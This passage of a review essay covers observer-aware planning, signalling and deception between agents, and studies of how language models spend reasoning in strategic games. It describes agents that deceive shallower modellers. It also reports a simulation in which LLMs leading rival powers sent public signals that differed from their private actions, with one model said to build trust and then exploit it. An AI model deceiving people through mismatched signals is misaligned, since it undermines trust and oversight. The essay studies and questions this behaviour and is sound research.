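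The weight w represents how much the robot gains from what the observer does with the belief. If a correct guess leads a waiter to clear the table in time, and this is worth 10 to the robot, then w should be 10. An interactive POMDP would calculate this value, but an observer-aware planner relies on the designer to set it. If the designer sets it too high, the robot will put effort into conveying information that the observer has no use for.

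*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) studies observers who see only part of what happens. The agent knows what the observer can see, and assumes that the observer updates by Bayes' rule and expects the agent to act nearly efficiently. In one maze, a robot had three possible goals, and the observer could see only one row of cells. On its way to the left-hand goal, the robot entered the leftmost visible cell and came back to it several times before moving on. In another maze, where the observer noticed the robot only half the time, the robot took a longer route with more visible cells.

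The table compares these plans with those with the lowest movement penalty. The planner minimised the total penalty, which measures how far the observer's beliefs fell short and, for legibility and predictable actions, also includes the movement penalty of 0.01 a step. Later steps count slightly less in both penalties.

| Behaviour | Total penalty, observer-aware | Total penalty, cheapest plan | Movement penalty, observer-aware | Movement penalty, cheapest plan |
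|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legible, left goal | 3.59 | 4.12 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Legible, middle goal | 3.10 | 3.56 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Legible, noticed half the time | 3.02 | 3.26 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Explicable | 1.05 | 1.51 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Predictable actions | 1.61 | 3.41 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Predictable positions | 2.46 | 8.40 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The robot could become explicable, or make its actions predictable, without moving further than the shortest plan required, by choosing well among routes of similar length. Becoming legible always took extra movement, and for the middle goal the movement penalty rose by more than 60%.

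The movement penalty also prevented a failure in which a robot planning to make its actions predictable could walk into a dead end and push "down" forever. The observer, who thought the robot was somewhere else, kept correctly predicting "down". Lepers and colleagues also proved that planning of this kind over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, as it is for ordinary POMDPs, so the problem is hard even when the observer is assumed to be passive.

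Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, measured the trade-off between legibility and plan length in nine standard planning domains. Their program generated up to 200 plans for each problem and picked the one with the highest value of legibility minus γ times length. With γ at zero, the chosen plans scored 1.54 times as high on legibility as the shortest plans, but were 2.09 times as long. With γ at 0.01, the figures were 1.16 and 1.36. With γ at 0.1, they were 1.01 and 1.00, so the program was in effect choosing the shortest plan.

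These averages cover large differences between domains. When the observer could see every action, plans for moving around a campus became 32% more legible and 10% longer. In an intrusion-detection domain, legibility did not improve. In a block-stacking domain, legibility rose to 2.44 times its original level, but the plans became more than six times as long, because repeating some loops of actions kept making the goal clearer. With γ at 0.01, searching 200 candidate plans instead of 50 raised the legibility ratio only from 1.13 to 1.16, while the length ratio rose from 1.18 to 1.36. Persiani and Hellström conclude that it is hard to tell in advance how much legibility a new domain will allow.

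### Friendly and hostile observers at once

An agent may want one observer to recognise its goal and another to miss it. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, give the example of a truck that has to deliver two of four packages. Two of the packages are at factory A and two are at factory B. A friendly observer can tell which factory each package came from, but a hostile one can't tell the packages apart. If the truck takes one package from each factory, the friend is left with four possible pairs and the enemy with six. If it takes both from A, the friend knows which packages they are, while the enemy still has six possible pairs.

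Kulkarni and colleagues score a plan by taking the number of goals the enemy still considers possible, subtracting the number the friend still considers possible, and dividing by the largest possible difference. The first plan scores (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4 and the second scores 1. The planner can also require that the plan leave the enemy with at least k possible goals and the friend with at most j. If the goals are equally likely, the enemy then identifies the true one with probability at most 1/k, and the friend with probability at least 1/j.

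Results on harder problems were modest. In three standard domains with five possible goals each, the average scores were 0.26, 0.24 and 0.36, which means the enemy was typically left with only about one to one and a half more possible goals than the friend. Kulkarni and colleagues' method still did better than planners that aimed only to inform or only to hide. A slower method that finds the best plan of a given length scored higher in three simpler domains but couldn't handle these harder ones. Both methods need to know what each observer can see, and neither can give different impressions to two observers who see the same things.

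### Deceiving a shallower modeller

A partner who works out that the row player will insist on A for two rounds and then adapt can exploit that plan. A switcher who goes along after one round earns 1 in each of the remaining nine rounds, a total of 9. If the partner instead holds out for a second round, the row player concludes that the partner is stubborn and gives way. The partner then earns 2 in each of the remaining eight rounds, a total of 16. The row player earns 8, which is less than it would have earned by giving way from the start.

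The row player can't protect itself just by adding this partner to its list of models. A planner with a fixed depth of reasoning models others as reasoning less deeply than it does. To represent the deeper partner, it would need a model that contained a full copy of its own reasoning, including that same model. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this to the self-reference behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If the planner reasoned one level deeper, a partner one level deeper still would have the same advantage.

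Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, simulated this kind of planning with a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver thinks the sender either makes offers at random or has a minimum share it wants to keep. Refusing low offers makes the second kind of sender offer more but has no effect on a random one, so the receiver accepts whatever a random sender offers.

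A sender who can simulate this reasoning pretends to be random. It opens with a generous offer, which a sender of the second kind would hardly ever make. Once the receiver believes the sender is random, the sender lowers its offers sharply. The receiver keeps this belief because a random sender is equally likely to make any series of offers. The deceptive sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the type of sender.

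The receiver goes wrong because Bayes' rule only compares the explanations it already has. They can all fit badly, and their probabilities will still add up to 100%. Alon and colleagues therefore added a separate check, in a model they call the ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph). It tests each explanation in two ways:

- The receiver simulates many series of offers from that type of sender and checks whether the real series looks typical. One version compresses each series with the program gzip, because a series with too many repeated offers compresses unusually well.
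- The receiver checks whether its own total reward is within the range it should expect from that type.

For example, a random sender's offers average 0.5, so a receiver who accepts them all should collect about 6 over 12 rounds, give or take about 1.1. A deceiver who offers 0.5 once and then 0.1 eleven times gives the receiver only 1.6. The receiver can tell from this low total that the sender isn't random, even without understanding how the deception works.

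If every explanation fails, the receiver stops relying on its models. In the ultimatum game, it refuses all further offers. In a zero-sum game, it plays the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff. Refusing all offers hurts both players, but a sender who can simulate the receiver will foresee the refusals and make better offers. In one setting, the check reduced the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's by more than 40%.

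A fairer split doesn't always leave the receiver better off. Against one type of deceiver, some settings of the checks cut the receiver's own reward by more than half. Strict settings also wrongly flagged senders who really were random, and the receiver then gave up money needlessly. One type of deceiver took part only when the checks were loose, because offers that looked honest left it with too little. No setting was best against every sender, and a deceiver who knows the rule can behave just well enough to pass.

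Alon and colleagues argue that, to profit, a deceiver must at some point depart from the behaviour it is imitating. This is true of the sender who pretends to be random, but not of the concert partner who pretends to be stubborn. That partner does exactly what a stubborn one would do in all ten rounds, and the row player earns exactly what it should expect from a stubborn partner, so neither check would find anything wrong.

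### Keeping one account instead of two

A deceiver has to keep track of both what is true, to choose well, and what others are supposed to believe. In 2011 the psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers argued that self-deception evolved partly because it removes this burden. People who believe their own story don't have to maintain a second one. They also show fewer signs of lying, and others punish them less if the story turns out to be false. People can deceive themselves without hiding a fact they already know, because if they stop looking as soon as the evidence is flattering, they never learn the unflattering part.

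Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested part of this in 2019, in two experiments with 688 people in total. After a difficult task, half the participants learned that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. These participants became more overconfident in their private estimates of their performance. Schwardmann and van der Weele also used partly random feedback to raise some people's confidence, which made those people more persuasive.

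This supports the idea that people deceive themselves to persuade others, but the experiments didn't measure whether self-deception saves effort. The evidence on effort is indirect. In a 2017 review of laboratory studies, Kristina Suchotzki and colleagues found that people take longer to lie than to tell the truth.

One objection is that liars run little risk of being caught. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found in 2006 that people correctly told lies from truths only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that such studies mostly involve strangers, low stakes and no chance to ask questions, all of which make lies harder to spot.

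Another objection is that false beliefs also affect the believer's own choices. Suppose a builder has a 50% chance of finishing a difficult job on time but believes it is 80%. The job earns 10 if it is on time and loses 15 if it is late. The builder accepts, expecting to gain 5, but would lose 2.5 on average. A deliberate liar could tell the client 80% and still turn down the job. Self-deception is therefore worthwhile only if the extra persuasion and the saved effort are worth more than mistakes like this one.

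### When one plan can serve all three purposes

Agents with shared interests have no reason to deceive each other. Alon and colleagues point out that influencing a partner with the same goal usually means giving them information they lack. The agent then needs only one account of the facts, and its partner has no reason to distrust what it reveals. If both concert-goers preferred A, choosing A would be the best move and also the clearest way to show that preference.

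However, communicating can take extra effort even when agents share interests. The legible robot had the same interests as its observer but still had to walk further. The agent avoids this trade-off only if one of its least-effort plans is also the most informative. That plan is then best whatever the weight w, so the agent doesn't need to know w. This happened with explicable behaviour and predictable actions in Lepers and colleagues' mazes. If the least-effort and most informative plans differ only slightly, as in the campus domain, a rough estimate of w may be enough.

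A simple strategy can also serve all three purposes if it takes little computation and is easy for others to learn. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's model, the nesting of models ends when one agent models another as a simple rule. A partner who recognises such a rule solves one planning problem instead of M^l, and is more likely to find the response the agent wants. Tit for tat works this way in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the best response to it is to cooperate until near the end.

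But the agent must gain from being predicted. Always choosing heads in Matching Pennies is the simplest kind of strategy, but it loses every round once the opponent notices. In the Battle of the Sexes, always choosing one's favourite concert is equally simple and works well against a partner who adapts, but not against one who always chooses their own favourite.

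## How language models and people divide their effort

A language model that writes out its reasoning before it acts leaves a record, or trace, of where its effort went. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) followed a 14-billion-parameter model through 250 games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players scored 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the cooperator scored 0. Each game lasted 30 rounds, but the prompt gave only a 70% chance of another round each time. It also showed the ten most recent rounds.

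The model played 50 games against each of five fixed opponents. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, one played tit for tat, and one, known as grim, cooperated until the model defected and then defected from then on. The prompt didn't identify the opponent.

The model spent about 31% of its trace identifying the opponent when it faced the two opponents that never varied. It spent half that share on identifying the more ambiguous ones, while rereading the record and reversing earlier conclusions took up about 46% of the trace by the middle of a game and 50% late in the game. The model didn't necessarily spend less effort on the harder opponents, because rereading the record is part of working out who the opponent is. If rereading counts as modelling, then modelling the harder opponents took up more than 60% of the trace.

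The table shows how far through the trace the model's belief about its opponent typically settled, and what the reasoning changed.

| Opponent | Belief settled at | Correct identification, before → after reasoning | Probability of best action, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 29% | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Always cooperates | 40% | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Random | 67% | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
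| Grim | 82% | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Tit for tat | 88% | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

The choice of action settled only 98% of the way through the trace, so beliefs generally came first. The model rarely recognised the random opponent but usually played well against it, because defecting is best against a random player and the model tended to defect when it was unsure. This tendency made it play worse against tit for tat, where cooperating is best, and it would have done better there without reasoning.

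In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with a wrong identification, the model had identified the strategy correctly earlier. In one such round, it was almost certain of tit for tat from about the 50th sentence of its reasoning until the 67th, when it reread an old defection, and it had dropped the idea by the 75th. The 94.6% is less striking given that the model already answered tit for tat in about half of all rounds before it had reasoned, and that its answers swung so widely that a long trace had many chances to pass through the right one.

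Some wrong identifications were also reasonable. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the visible record fits tit for tat, grim and constant defection equally well. Defecting again could still be a mistake. With a 70% chance of another round, continued mutual defection is worth 3.3 in total. Switching to cooperation earns nothing in the first round but is worth 7 in total against tit for tat, while trying it once against an opponent that never cooperates loses 1. Trying cooperation is therefore worthwhile if the model thinks tit for tat is more than about 21% likely.

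### What the probes can detect

To track the model's predictions partway through its reasoning, Tirapongprasert and colleagues cut the trace after each sentence and asked a multiple-choice question about the opponent or the next move, which the model answered without reasoning further. They recorded the probability it gave each option. They also deleted sentences one at a time and measured how much the predictions for later text changed, which helped separate influential sentences from padding.

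This kind of probe measures what the model would answer if someone stopped it and asked. The question lists the five possible opponents, so it may prompt an idea that the model hadn't yet generated.

The written trace is also incomplete. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a third tool, which translates activity inside the network into words the model is inclined to produce. They found words about exploitation 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model first wrote one. Other ideas, such as risk, often appeared inside the network in rounds where the model never wrote about them. The share of text on a topic is therefore only a rough guide to the share of computation devoted to it.

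### Counting tokens

In *SAGE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several agents built on language models and sorted the agents' tokens by purpose. In one game, Liar's Dice, players make claims about hidden dice and can challenge each other's claims. The table gives averages per game against six styles of opponent. The remaining tokens went to the rules and the state of the game.

| Agent | Planning | Opponent | History | Total tokens | Payoff |
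|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 40% | 4% | 0% | 3,265 | 0.217 |
| SAGE | 15% | 21% | 48% | 10,837 | 0.494 |
| Agent-Pro | 22% | 14% | 45% | 48,236 | 0.472 |
| ReTA | 66% | 12% | 5% | 109,464 | 0.286 |
| EMO | 16% | 48% | 16% | 117,748 | 0.011 |
| Suspicion-Agent | 13% | 78% | 4% | 122,853 | 0.222 |
| Hypothetical Minds | 1% | 4% | 94% | 543,649 | 0.472 |

Suspicion-Agent, which tries to infer its opponent's intentions, used about 95,000 tokens a game on the opponent. The plain model used 120 and earned almost as much. SAGE, Chen and colleagues' own agent, earned the most, while dividing its tokens fairly evenly and using few overall. However, SAGE starts from an equilibrium strategy that a separate program computed beforehand, and the token count doesn't include that work. Halpern and Pass's players similarly get their strategies without effort.

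The value of modelling the opponent also varied by game. In Liar's Dice, removing SAGE's estimate of the opponent's style lowered its payoff by 0.06, while removing the equilibrium strategy lowered it by 0.22. In Goofspiel, where players bid cards for prizes and the opponents had easily recognisable bidding habits, removing the style estimate lowered the payoff by 0.97 and removing the equilibrium strategy lowered it by 0.33.

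These agents differ in many ways besides how they divide their tokens, so the table can't show what any of them would gain by moving tokens from one task to another. The counts also include text the agents only read, which probably explains much of the history column.

### Making a prediction and using one

Another way to measure the value of modelling is to give an agent the result directly. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, did this with a game of hide-and-seek that works like Matching Pennies, with the seeker as the matcher. The opponents were programs, so the researchers knew exactly what each one expected the language model to do.

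GPT-5.4 first estimated what its opponent expected. When Xie and colleagues replaced this estimate with the true figure, the model's typical error in forecasting the opponent's move fell from about 21 percentage points to 12, and it made the best choice in 96% of decisions, up from 67%. The test covered only 54 decisions from six matches, and using the supplied belief may not take much skill. For example, if a hider expects the seeker to look on the left, the seeker should usually look on the right.

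Asking the model to report the opponent's belief before forecasting the opponent's move didn't reliably improve the forecast. In 24 other matches, the typical forecast error was 24 points with the report and 25 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The reported beliefs were less accurate than always answering 50%.

More reasoning didn't steadily raise payoffs either, though Xie and colleagues tested this on smaller open models rather than GPT-5.4. When hiding from an opponent that models how others learn, GPT-OSS-20B chose correctly 48.4% of the time with low reasoning effort, 47.0% with medium and 47.7% with high, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

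The effect of writing down a prediction before acting depended on the model and its role. With predictions, GPT-5.4 scored about 9 points more per 50-round match as a hider, but showed no clear difference as a seeker. Against a program that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones, Qwen2.5-32B scored 27 points less as a seeker and 32 less as a hider when it wrote down predictions.

A model can also hold useful information about its opponent and fail to act on it. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple probes to read an opponent's strategy from the internal activity of three open models. In about 95% of repeated two-action games, a best response to the strategy the probe inferred would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama 3.1 70B closed only about a third of the gap between the payoff from random play and the best possible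 payoff.

The probes were trained on the opponents' true strategies, so they may pick up information that the model does not use. A probe given only the raw record of play identified the opponent's strategy nearly as well, which suggests that a tally of past moves would have been enough. The models failed to work out the best response to something like that tally, but they had little room to do so because they were told to answer with a single letter and no explanation.

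Sobotka and colleagues also wrote the decoded beliefs into the prompt. This changed what the models did, but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. GPT-5.4 made better use of supplied beliefs in the hide-and-seek test, perhaps because it could reason before it answered.

Newer models also play better when they are given a prediction of their opponent's play than when they must make their own. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) had twelve models play 50 computer-generated betting games with hidden cards. In a separate test against programmed opponents, telling a model exactly how its opponent would play raised its margin by an average of 0.72 chips a game. In five games that the researchers could solve exactly, this information moved GPT-5.4 from 81% of the way between the worst and best responses to essentially the best response. Larger thinking budgets raised margins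 by 0.06 to 0.53 chips in all four model families tested, but the gain was statistically significant in only one.

Shadarevian and colleagues also had a language model score the reasoning behind nearly 10,000 moves. Models that reasoned more about hidden cards tended to win more in the games where those cards mattered most, and models that planned ahead more tended to win more in games that rewarded planning. Reasoning about the opponent showed no such link. Each match was a single deal against an unidentified opponent, so the models could learn little about that opponent. The best models also had less need to reason about the opponent. In the games with a known equilibrium, 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions were best responses to an opponent playing that equilibrium.

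### Adjusting to the opponent's label

Models can also change their play with little effort when the prompt describes the opponent. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models play a game won by the guess closest to two thirds of the average guess. The prompt said that the other players were humans, other AI models, or AI models like the one guessing. Twenty-one models guessed lower against AI models, typically guessing 20 against humans and 0 against AI. The other seven, mostly older or smaller models, made no clear distinction or followed an odd pattern. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed 50 against everyone.

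Kim interprets the adjustment as a sign of self-awareness, but a model could produce it from memory. This game is often taught in classrooms, and a model's training data may include both the equilibrium, 0, and the fact that people usually guess well above it. The model could then match a number to the label without simulating anyone's reasoning.

The models never played against the opponents described to them, so the guesses have no payoffs. Guessing 0 against AI models isn't necessarily a good choice. If a quarter of a large group guessed 33 and the rest guessed 0, the average would be about 8 and the best guess would be between 5 and 6.

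### Signals and actions in simulated crises

The models in these experiments had little or no reason to manage their image. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave models a reason to do so by placing them in simulated nuclear crises. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the other side's next action, and then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Payne scored the options from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the options, not the scores.

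Signals and actions matched about 70% of the time overall. The rate was 72–75% for Claude and GPT-5.2 but 50% for Gemini. Claude's signals matched its actions most often when little was at stake, at 84%. Its actions were more aggressive than it had announced 70% of the time at middle levels of escalation and 60% of the time at high levels.

Payne concludes that Claude deliberately built trust at low stakes and used it later. Some of Claude's written explanations show that it knew it was going further than expected. But a model that always announced mild actions out of habit would also exceed its signals more often as its actions became more extreme, so this pattern alone doesn't establish that Claude had a plan.

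An agent's image can also matter even if the agent didn't plan it. On turn 18 of a game with a deadline at turn 20, GPT-5.2 announced an action scored at 350 but took one scored at 80. On the next turn, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of empty threats and forecast a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 announced and chose a large nuclear campaign. One of the simulation's random accidents then turned the campaign into all-out war.

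Payne's method separates the three tasks more clearly than the other experiments do, but it doesn't measure how the models would divide their effort if they could choose, because every model had to assess, forecast, signal and act on every turn. The gap between signal and action also measures a result of image management rather than the thinking behind it.

### Attention and influence in people

People don't leave a written trace, so researchers have to measure their effort in other ways. In *Attention in games*, Avoyan and Schotter (2020) studied people who had to divide their attention between two games. Certain features of a game attracted attention, and the amount one game received also depended on the other game. An observer therefore can't predict how hard someone will think about a negotiation from that negotiation alone, because a more absorbing one may draw their effort away.

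People don't reliably divide their attention as they planned. In *Planned vs. Actual Attention*, participants had ten seconds to decide how to split a fixed amount of time between two games. They then played both with no time limit while an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. The planned and actual splits differed, which can change the outcome in games where people choose differently after thinking for longer.

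Eye movements can also show how people divide their attention within a game. *Measuring Attention and Strategic Behavior in Games with Private Information* reports that people often didn't look at payoffs they needed to work out the equilibrium response. How long they looked at the key payoffs partly predicted their choices, even from one trial to the next. Looking time is only indirect evidence of a player's task, since a player may look at an opponent's payoff to predict the opponent or to decide what impression to give.

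Brain scans offer some evidence that people take their own influence on others into account. In 2008 Alan Hampton, Peter Bossaerts and John O'Doherty scanned people playing a repeated game in which an employer could inspect or not and an employee could work or shirk. They compared fictitious play, in which the employee predicts inspections only from past inspections, with a rule in which the employee also allows for the employer's reaction to the employee's last move, and so expects more inspections after shirking.

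The second rule fitted people's choices better. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, tracked this rule's predicted rewards more closely than those of simpler rules. Activity in the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain, tracked updates to players' estimates of their own influence.

These signals are correlations, and a stronger signal doesn't mean that a person spent more effort. A person can also allow for their influence on someone without trying to use it. The employee may expect more inspections after shirking just to predict the employer better, without trying to change what the employer believes.

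### Measuring all three tasks together

None of these experiments measures all three tasks under one budget. The token counts have no category for image management, and the attention studies measure how people divide effort between games or payoffs rather than between the three tasks.

A fuller experiment could give a language model a fixed number of tokens and an opponent that learns from its moves, then vary whether the opponent can see those moves. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) already do something similar with a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They tell the model either that future opponents will see its choice or that the choice is anonymous, and measure concern for image as the difference in how often it cooperates. Also counting the tokens it uses for each purpose could show whether a model puts more effort into its image when others are watching, and whether it then puts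 less into predicting the opponent or choosing its move.
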